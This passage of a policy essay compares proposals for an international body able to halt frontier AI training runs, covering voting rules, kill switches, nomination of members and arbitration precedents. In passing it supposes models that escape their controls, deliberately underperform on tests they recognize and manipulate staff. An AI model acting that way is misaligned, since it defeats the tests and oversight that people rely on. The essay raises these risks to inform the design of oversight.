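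Another likely objection is that inspections could expose secrets. The inspectors would read a rival's training code and data, under supervision and without taking copies, and both powers would receive the technical body's findings. The panel that reviewed the Iraq inspections had advised against giving governments such information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secrets could leak, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse, but concede that neither government is yet worried enough to sign.

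### A majority for one country

MIRI's draft would stop companies from building more powerful AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, is a plan for building it jointly. The note defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that set up a worldwide network of communications satellites from 1964.

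Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. These four would have seats because they could threaten to withhold equipment from an American project that left them out.

Voting power depends on investment. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Countries that agree not to train their own frontier models share another 10 per cent. Later investors can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies among them get no vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).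 These decisions include what goals developers give a model, whether to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. Everyone except the United States would have a combined 48 per cent. The United States could therefore block any decision, while four other founders together could block a major one.

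Forethought's examples of major decisions do not include pausing a training run. Unless the members added it, the United States could vote down a pause even if every other member supported it. The founders would have more control after training, because four of them could block the finished model's deployment. That might be too late if the danger arose during training, as it does in the hypothetical laboratory.

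The plan also includes safeguards to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut them down. If technically possible, the founders would also split the encrypted weights among themselves, so that unlocking a model required six of them.

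The proposal leaves open whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, nine countries could each veto continuing the project, and New Zealand could halt it with perhaps 2 per cent of the votes. A disagreement would then lead to a shutdown by default, even if the American majority wanted to continue. If several governments had to act together, the switches would be harder to misuse but slower to use. If the United States had to be one of those governments, the switches would not restrain it.

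Unlike the order at the Turów mine, a working switch would not depend on the host's obedience, but it would be dangerous. Any government with access could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, and hackers would have nine sets of officials to target. Using a switch would also require no finding about safety, so a government could act without showing anyone a test result. The switches would probably have to sit inside data centres that the host's police guard.

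### China as an outsider

China gets no founding seat because the author presumes the United States would not accept one. It could join later as an ordinary investor. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but gets no founding seat either, because including it would make Chinese participation less likely. MIRI's drafters also leave Taiwan off the Council and hope it will declare itself bound by their treaty, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

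If China stayed outside but stopped training frontier models, it would count as a country "in good standing". In return it would get cheap but restricted use of the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. The plan distributes half of the reserved 10 per cent of equity equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would receive a little under 1 per cent. Seats on the board of governors go to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, so China would have to invest to get one.

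For China, this amounts to a permanent halt order from a body that its main rival controls. The evidence on courts and inspectors does not prove that China would refuse, since states have accepted decisions from bodies without their nationals when the incentives were strong enough. But those states were not giving up a technology they expected to decide the balance of power. The main penalty for refusing would be exclusion from AI trade, and the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips.

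Forethought lists the exclusion of China among the plan's disadvantages, because it could lead to a race or a conflict. The author still prefers the plan to a project led by the United Nations. A UN project would have more legitimacy, but it would be harder to achieve, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could stall in the Security Council. The author calls the plan's membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it because the likely alternative is American control without any partners.

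### A board for technical questions only

Another proposal, from 2025, would give a centralized AI project a safety board that deals only with technical safety questions. Governments would have less to bargain over when filling its seats, and a member's nationality should matter less if the question is whether a test was sound. Technical criteria also helped ITER's partners accept the French regulator's hold.

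The decision to halt a training run is only partly technical. Suppose a model escapes its controls in three tests out of a hundred. Experts from rival countries may agree on that number and still disagree about whether it justifies a halt when a competitor is a month behind. The board could avoid this argument if the members had agreed beforehand that any escape stops the run. They would still have to bargain over the threshold, but before anyone knew whose laboratory it would stop.

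A narrow remit also makes it easy for a government that dislikes an order to complain that the board has strayed from science into policy. American officials made similar complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body. If each government can decide for itself where the board's authority ends, the limit works as another national veto.

### The case for more countries

An uncontrolled AI could harm countries that have no say in either MIRI's Council or Forethought's project. Torbisco-Casals argues that those bound by a court should have a voice in it. This argument applies fairly strongly to MIRI's treaty, under which a country such as Brazil or Nigeria would accept limits on its own research that two foreign governments could change.

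China has made the most prominent official case for wider membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and for discussion of a governing institution within the United Nations. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

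China would gain from this, since the United States would have less influence in a body of 190 states than in one of nine allies. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with a two-power Council, which would give China a veto and developing countries nothing. An equal right to develop AI could also conflict with a safety veto if countries that are behind see a halt as a way of keeping them behind. But countries with no advanced laboratories would share the danger of a reckless training run and have little to lose by stopping it, so they might vote for a halt more readily than either great power.

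The voting rule limits how far membership can grow. Under consensus, every new member of Scher and colleagues' Council would have a veto, so France, if it joined, could also use its veto to protect its own laboratories. Under majority voting, more members would not cause deadlock, but they could outvote the United States and China, which might then decline to join. As a compromise, the draft lets the Council invite other countries to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

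The United States opposes bodies with wider membership for reasons beyond the fear of losing votes. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI that can only report on evidence. Its 40 members serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although two of the members were American, and said the UN should not be governing AI.

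### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November".

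According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

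Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The press accounts describe the agreement as an understanding between the presidents and do not mention a separate session of the dialogue or any results on testing.

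The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not apply to the hypothetical laboratory's training run.

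Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both leaders wanted regulations, but VOA reports that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, and China objected. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

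As of late November 2026, no international body has a standing power to stop AI training runs worldwide. The European Commission comes closest. Since August it has been able to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but it cannot stop training in Texas or Shenzhen. The UN Security Council could in principle order a state to halt a project it judged a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

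## Combining balanced nomination with independent decision rules

Under MIRI's draft treaty either great power could veto a pause, and under Forethought's plan the United States could vote one down by itself. A hybrid design, with balanced nominations but independent decision rules, is meant to create a body that neither a host state nor its rival controls. Its drafters have to decide who nominates members, who can reject a nominee, who fills a seat that a government keeps empty, and who votes. They also have to decide whether votes are secret, what evidence triggers a halt, how long the halt lasts, and who can override it. A weak rule on even one of these points can give a government back the veto that the other rules removed.

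### A worked example with seven members

Suppose a safety body has seven members, with two from the host, two from its rival and three neutral. Four votes are enough to order a halt. A member who judges independently is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the training run is dangerous or safe, and one member's mistakes are unrelated to another's. These numbers are illustrative.

If all seven members judge independently, at least four recognize a real danger in 96.7 per cent of cases. The body stops a safe run only when at least four members are wrong, which happens in 3.3 per cent of cases.

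If the national members always vote for their own side, the host's two oppose every halt and the rival's two support every halt, so a halt needs two of the three neutral votes. The chance that at least two of the three neutral members are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6 per cent, so the body would halt 10.4 per cent of safe runs. A panel of only the three neutral members, deciding by majority, would have the same error rate.

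| Who votes loyally | What a halt needs | Real danger halted | Safe run halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Four votes | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Both states' members | Four votes | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Only the host's members | Four votes | 73.7% | 0.7% |
| Only the rival's members | Four votes | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| Both states' members | Three votes | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Both states' members | Four votes, including the host's members | 0% | 0% |

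Loyal voting does less damage when members on both sides do it, because their votes cancel out. If only the host instructs its members, the body misses about a quarter of real dangers, and the rival then has a reason to instruct its members too. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* cites the arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto, who sees a similar problem in arbitration, where both sides could choose impartial arbitrators but neither wants to risk being the only one to do so.

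A three-vote rule catches nearly every danger, but it lets the rival's members stop a run with the help of one neutral member. The host would lose almost half of its safe runs. Requiring the host's members to agree to a stop has the opposite effect, because it gives the host a national veto over stopping its own runs.

False halts also make up a larger share of all halts when real dangers are rare. If the body hears 100 alarms and ten are real, the four-vote rule with loyal national members would produce about nine correct halts and nine false ones. Seven independent members would produce about ten correct halts and three false ones.

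The least realistic assumption is that members make unrelated mistakes. They would probably all read the same test report, and if it misled everyone in the same way, seven members would be no more accurate than one. Using two separate teams of testers might therefore improve decisions more than adding two members.

### Choosing national members from the other side's list

Governments usually name their own nationals, so they can pick people who already lean their way. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) found in experiments with professional arbitrators that the appointment itself can also affect a person's judgement. In one experiment, described in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, 266 participants read about an invented dispute and decided how to divide its costs. Those told that one side had appointed them were about 20 percentage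 points more likely to make the other side pay than those who did not know who had appointed them. The experiment measured individual opinions about costs, where arbitrators have a lot of discretion, not what a panel would decide together.

Puig's remedy is to hide from arbitrators which side chose them. This could work for neutral members, at least until they guessed from the arguments who had chosen them. It would do little to make a Chinese or American member impartial, because that member already knows which government expects loyalty.

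A better way to fill the national seats is to let each state choose from a list of the other's nationals. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) does this in disputes between governments. On a full panel of five, each side picks two citizens of the other side. According to the CUSMA Secretariat, which uses the agreement's Canadian initials, the chair may come from any country.

A three-member panel heard the American complaint about Mexico's limits on genetically engineered corn. *The Fifth USMCA Panel* (2023) infers from the selection rule that Mexico picked the American, Jean Kalicki, and the United States picked the Mexican, Hugo Perezcano Díaz. The panel ruled against Mexico in December 2024, and Mexico withdrew the limits in February 2025. Mexico also faced threats of American tariffs at the time, which explain its compliance at least as well as the panel's membership does.

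Choosing from the other side's list should keep out the most partisan nominees. *The USMCA Chapter 31 Dispute Settlement Roster Is Set* (2020) notes that the rule is rare and gives each country an unusually strong interest in whom the others nominate. Five of the 20 people Canada and Mexico had put forward were former members or staff of the WTO's Appellate Body.

The mechanism can fail if a government lists only loyalists, because its rival must then choose among them. It can also fail if the rival picks the weakest candidates, or people who dislike their own government. The host would then have two nationals on the body but nobody it trusted, which defeats the purpose of giving it seats.

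An independent check on the lists would reduce these risks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a technical safety board for a project run by the United States alone, and points to the American board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates that board's five members, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help. No more than three members may belong to the same political party. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts on AI's dangers would be harder to identify, because researchers still disagree about what counts as expertise.

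### Choosing the neutral members

When national members vote with their governments, the neutral members decide every case, so governments will bargain hardest over the neutral seats. Arbitration agencies often fill such seats by sending both parties the same list of names. Each party strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the agency appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined rank.

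This works well only if both sides rank honestly. *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, by de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, compares it with shortlisting, in which one side cuts the list to just over half and the other picks from what remains. Suppose the host ranks five candidates from A (best) to E (worst), and the rival ranks them in reverse. If the host shortlists A, B and C, the rival picks C, the middle choice for both. The host cannot do better, because the rival would take D or E if either were on the shortlist.

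The researchers had 158 students play either striking and ranking or shortlisting for small sums of money, with four different sets of preferences. Under striking and ranking, at most half of the players were honest. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if it was among either player's two worst options, or if both players would have preferred another. Striking and ranking produced bad outcomes in 9 to 27 per cent of matches, depending on the preferences, and shortlisting in 3 to 18 per cent. Shortlisting did clearly better in three of the four sets and about equally well in the other.

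The students knew each other's preferences, but governments may hide theirs. Shortlisting also needs someone to supply the five names and both sides to take part, so it does not work if a government wants the seat to stay empty.

### Rejecting nominees and filling empty seats

A government needs some right to reject nominees, for example to keep out a suspected spy. Without a limit, that right can stop the body from forming. NAFTA had separate systems for two kinds of dispute, and only one limited how many nominees a government could reject.

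*Annex 1901.2*, a treaty text published by the Organization of American States, set up something close to a hybrid of balanced nomination and independent decision rules for disputes over duties on dumped or subsidized imports. Each country named at least 25 people to a common roster. Candidates could not take instructions from any government. Each side in a case could strike up to four of the other's nominees without giving a reason, and if a government failed to appoint anyone, its seats were filled by lot from its own candidates.

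These rules did not prevent members from voting along national lines. Under very similar rules in an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada, a panel on Canadian softwood lumber split three to two by nationality in 1993, and a review committee split two to one the next year. The United States lost but refunded the duties, partly because a domestic law made such rulings binding on its officials.

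NAFTA's system for general disputes let a government reject any panel nominee who was not on a roster, but there was no working roster. When Mexico challenged American limits on sugar imports, the United States argued that the other appointment rules could not apply without a roster, and no panel ever formed. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that the system produced no panels afterwards.

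Mexico's negotiator Jesús Seade later said in *Mexico's View of the Problems with the NAFTA Panel Appointment Process* (2018) that blocking had been a problem "only once", in a highly political case. But Lester, Manak and Arpas found in *Access to Trade Justice* (2018) that governments used the system much less after the sugar dispute. One successful block can discourage later complaints, and any halt order against a leading AI laboratory would also be highly political.

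*The NAFTA/USMCA Panel Blocking Issue Looks Like It Has Been Fixed (Probably)* (2019) describes the USMCA's stronger solution. If a government does not choose its panelists in time, a draw selects them. If the government accused of a breach does not take part in the draw, its opponent may fill those places with its own citizens. This discourages refusal, though the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* warns that a government might still find ways to obstruct the draw.

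Great powers would be very unlikely to let a rival fill their seats on a safety body. An outside authority could instead draw a name from an agreed list after 30 days, and the old member would stay until then. Filling seats quickly matters most for the neutral ones. In the seven-member example with loyal national members, one empty neutral seat cuts the share of real dangers halted from 89.6 to 64 per cent. Two empty neutral seats cut it to zero, because the rival's members and the last neutral member have only three votes between them.

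By filling vacant seats, an outside authority can keep a body working even after a member state leaves. In 2015 Croatia left a border arbitration with Slovenia after a scandal involving Slovenia's arbitrator. The tribunal's French president filled two vacant seats with a Norwegian and a Swiss, and the tribunal issued its award in 2017, but Croatia has never accepted it. A state can also distrust whoever makes the appointments, as China did when a Japanese judge appointed the South China Sea arbitrators.

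### What national members add besides votes

If national members always vote for their own side, making them advisers without votes would not change the body's decisions. But such advisers might satisfy nobody, as Elihu Root objected in 1920 when the designers of the world court considered using them. The host would also lose the reassurance of seeing its own member vote for a halt. The case for letting national members vote therefore depends on whether any would ever vote against their own side.

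National members might also help their colleagues judge better. The host's engineers would know how its laboratory runs tests and could notice a faulty one, while the rival's could notice a hazard the host had played down. Rogers argues in *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* that party-appointed arbitrators can act as devil's advocates, challenging a panel that would otherwise agree too quickly and overlook obvious alternatives. But she reports the view that openly partisan arbitrators lose influence with their colleagues, so a member who defends the host on every point may fail to persuade the others.

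*How social identity and social diversity affect judging* (Epstein and Knight, 2022) reviews the research on mixed benches. In American voting rights and affirmative action cases, white appeal judges decide more often for Black plaintiffs when a Black judge sits with them. Male judges decide more often for plaintiffs in sex discrimination cases when a woman is on the panel. In family cases, male judges tend to favour fathers and female judges mothers, but the difference shrinks when men and women sit together. Epstein and Knight think judges from a minority give their colleagues information or experience they would otherwise lack.

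This research is encouraging, but it concerns race and gender. The studies of nationality that Epstein and Knight cite mostly look at how individual judges vote. One Italian judge at the European Court of Human Rights dissented in 133 judgments about Italy. They call direct tests of diversity's benefits in court "scant". Nobody has shown that an American and a Chinese member would share what they knew about their own governments' AI projects, and secrecy laws might forbid it.

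A study of small claims courts in Israel found that Jewish and Arab judges each favoured litigants from their own group, and did so more strongly after terrorist attacks. A halt order would probably come during a crisis, when national feeling is also strongest.

Bosnia and Herzegovina's Constitutional Court resembles the seven-member example. By custom it has two Bosniak, two Croat and two Serb judges, and the president of the European Court of Human Rights appoints three foreign judges. According to a study that Epstein and Knight cite, the court's judges divide predictably along ethnic and national lines, and loyalty to the parties that appointed them does not fully explain this. A ban on government instructions would therefore not end these divisions.

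In 2000 the three foreign judges and two Bosniaks on Bosnia's Constitutional Court outvoted the Serbs and Croats five to four, ruling that the three peoples had equal status throughout the country. The ruling took effect largely because the international official overseeing the peace settlement imposed some of the changes. In 2023 the assembly of the mainly Serb region, Republika Srpska, voted to stop applying the court's decisions, and by early 2024 both Serb seats on the court were vacant. The foreign judges kept the court from deadlock, but they also became a target for the losing side. A safety body would have no outside official like Bosnia's to impose its orders.

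### Closed deliberations and published votes

The judicial trilemma supports single terms and published votes, but the discussions before a vote should stay closed so that members can change their minds and talk about secret test results. The main danger is a member who reports back to a government.

Croatia left its arbitration with Slovenia over a scandal of this kind. Recordings appeared to show Slovenia's arbitrator revealing the tribunal's discussions to Slovenia's representative and planning tactics with her. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* reports that Root himself passed a British arbitrator's private views to Washington in 1903, when he was both the American Secretary of War and an arbitrator over Alaska's boundary.

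Governments can also put pressure on members before they take their seats. In a NAFTA case that a Canadian investor brought against the United States, Justice Department officials met the American arbitrator before he accepted the role. He later recalled that they told him "we could lose NAFTA" if the United States lost. The United States won, but nobody can tell whether the remark affected the decision. A safety body could require members to publish every contact with a government about a case, but it would struggle to detect secret contacts.

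Closed deliberations make it harder for the host's member to act as its witness. Each member could still publish a signed opinion saying whether the body read the evidence and heard the objections, without revealing what colleagues said. Rogers points out that an arbitrator who writes separately on a minor point also confirms agreement with the rest. Such an opinion from the host's member could reassure the host more than an anonymous unanimous ruling, though a dissent from that member would make the host less confident in the ruling.

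### What triggers a halt

If states agree on the criteria in advance, board members have less room to vote along national lines. Hastings-Woodhouse would set lower thresholds for reporting a worrying ability than for stopping work, so that the board hears of a problem before it must act. Developers would report at regular intervals, after each specified increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.

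In the seven-member example, if clear criteria raised each neutral member's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, the body would halt 97.2 per cent of dangerous runs and 2.8 per cent of safe ones, even if national members stayed loyal to their states. This is slightly better than the result from seven independent members who are each right 80 per cent of the time. Clear criteria could therefore offset much of the effect of partisanship.

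The criteria can also be wrong. A test may miss a new kind of danger, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test that it recognizes. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet has a complete set of thresholds, and would see a reason to pause if there were clear evidence that good tests will not arrive soon. A host could see that rule as an indefinite halt. A safety body could let members act on a danger outside the agreed list, but only for a short time and with written reasons.

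### How long it lasts and who can override it

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately through a designated officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the pause in writing within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the plan to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

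In a joint project, a rival's engineer could halt a run just to delay it. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes the risk of sabotage and relies on the need for early approval to limit it. Making halts expire automatically would further protect the host. For example, one officer could stop a run for a day, three members could extend the halt to a week, and four could extend it for a month at a time. The three-vote rule would still stop nearly half of safe runs, but each would lose only a week. The host could simply wait for a halt to expire, so the body should be able to renew it on the same evidence.

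She would also require a supermajority to restart a paused run, once the developers had shown that it was safe. If that meant five of seven votes and the national members were loyal, a restart would need all three neutral members. Only 0.8 per cent of dangerous runs would restart, but 48.8 per cent of safe runs would stay stopped, the same share that the three-vote rule would halt. Her rule suits a board from one country better than one that includes a rival, where a monthly four-vote renewal gives the host a fairer chance.

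Someone should be able to correct a mistaken halt, but letting the host state override the body alone would give it a national veto. The governments could instead overrule the body jointly and publish their reasons. Under NAFTA, a commission of the three governments could overrule arbitrators' interpretations of the treaty in a similar way. A joint override prevents a state from lifting a halt on its own laboratory unilaterally. It can fail if a rival refuses to help correct a mistake, or if two great powers agree to excuse each other's dangerous runs while other countries bear part of the risk.

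### Whether states would accept the loss of control

Combining balanced nomination with independent decision rules takes away control that a powerful state may insist on before joining. According to Benvenisti and Downs in *Prospects for the Increased Independence of International Tribunals*, such states restrain tribunals by dominating nominations, setting the terms for reappointment and approving budgets. They can also overrule interpretations, renegotiate treaties, take disputes elsewhere or ignore rulings. Benvenisti and Downs expect states to use these tools more when a tribunal's decisions affect them more. An order to stop a great power's most advanced AI project would affect it more than almost any other decision.

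People who use arbitration are reluctant to give up choosing an arbitrator, even when much less is at stake. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79 per cent of respondents said that choosing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process, and only 7 per cent had a lot of confidence in institutions to choose well. Some states will give up the choice, as the Netherlands did when it dropped party-appointed arbitrators from its model investment treaty, but it was risking money rather than its military position.

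Benvenisti and Downs also argue that tribunals gain independence when powerful states disagree, because those states cannot easily act together to control them. The United States and China would be unlikely to cut a safety body's budget jointly or agree on how to discipline its members. But disagreement between states does not protect a body that one state can obstruct alone, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. A hybrid can remove a state's power to block appointments, but it cannot stop a state from leaving or from refusing to switch off its computers.

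The best reason for a great power to accept the four-vote rule is that its rival would also lose the power to block a halt. If each host's members had to agree to a halt, members loyal to the American or Chinese government could always block one in their own country. A government might prefer the four-vote rule if it feared a dangerous run in the other country more than a mistaken halt in its own. It would have to believe that the danger was serious and that inspectors would detect a secret project. The MIRI drafters say neither government is yet worried enough to sign even a treaty that leaves it a veto. The two governments might accept halts of a few days before they accepted indefinite ones, because a short mistaken halt would do them less harm.
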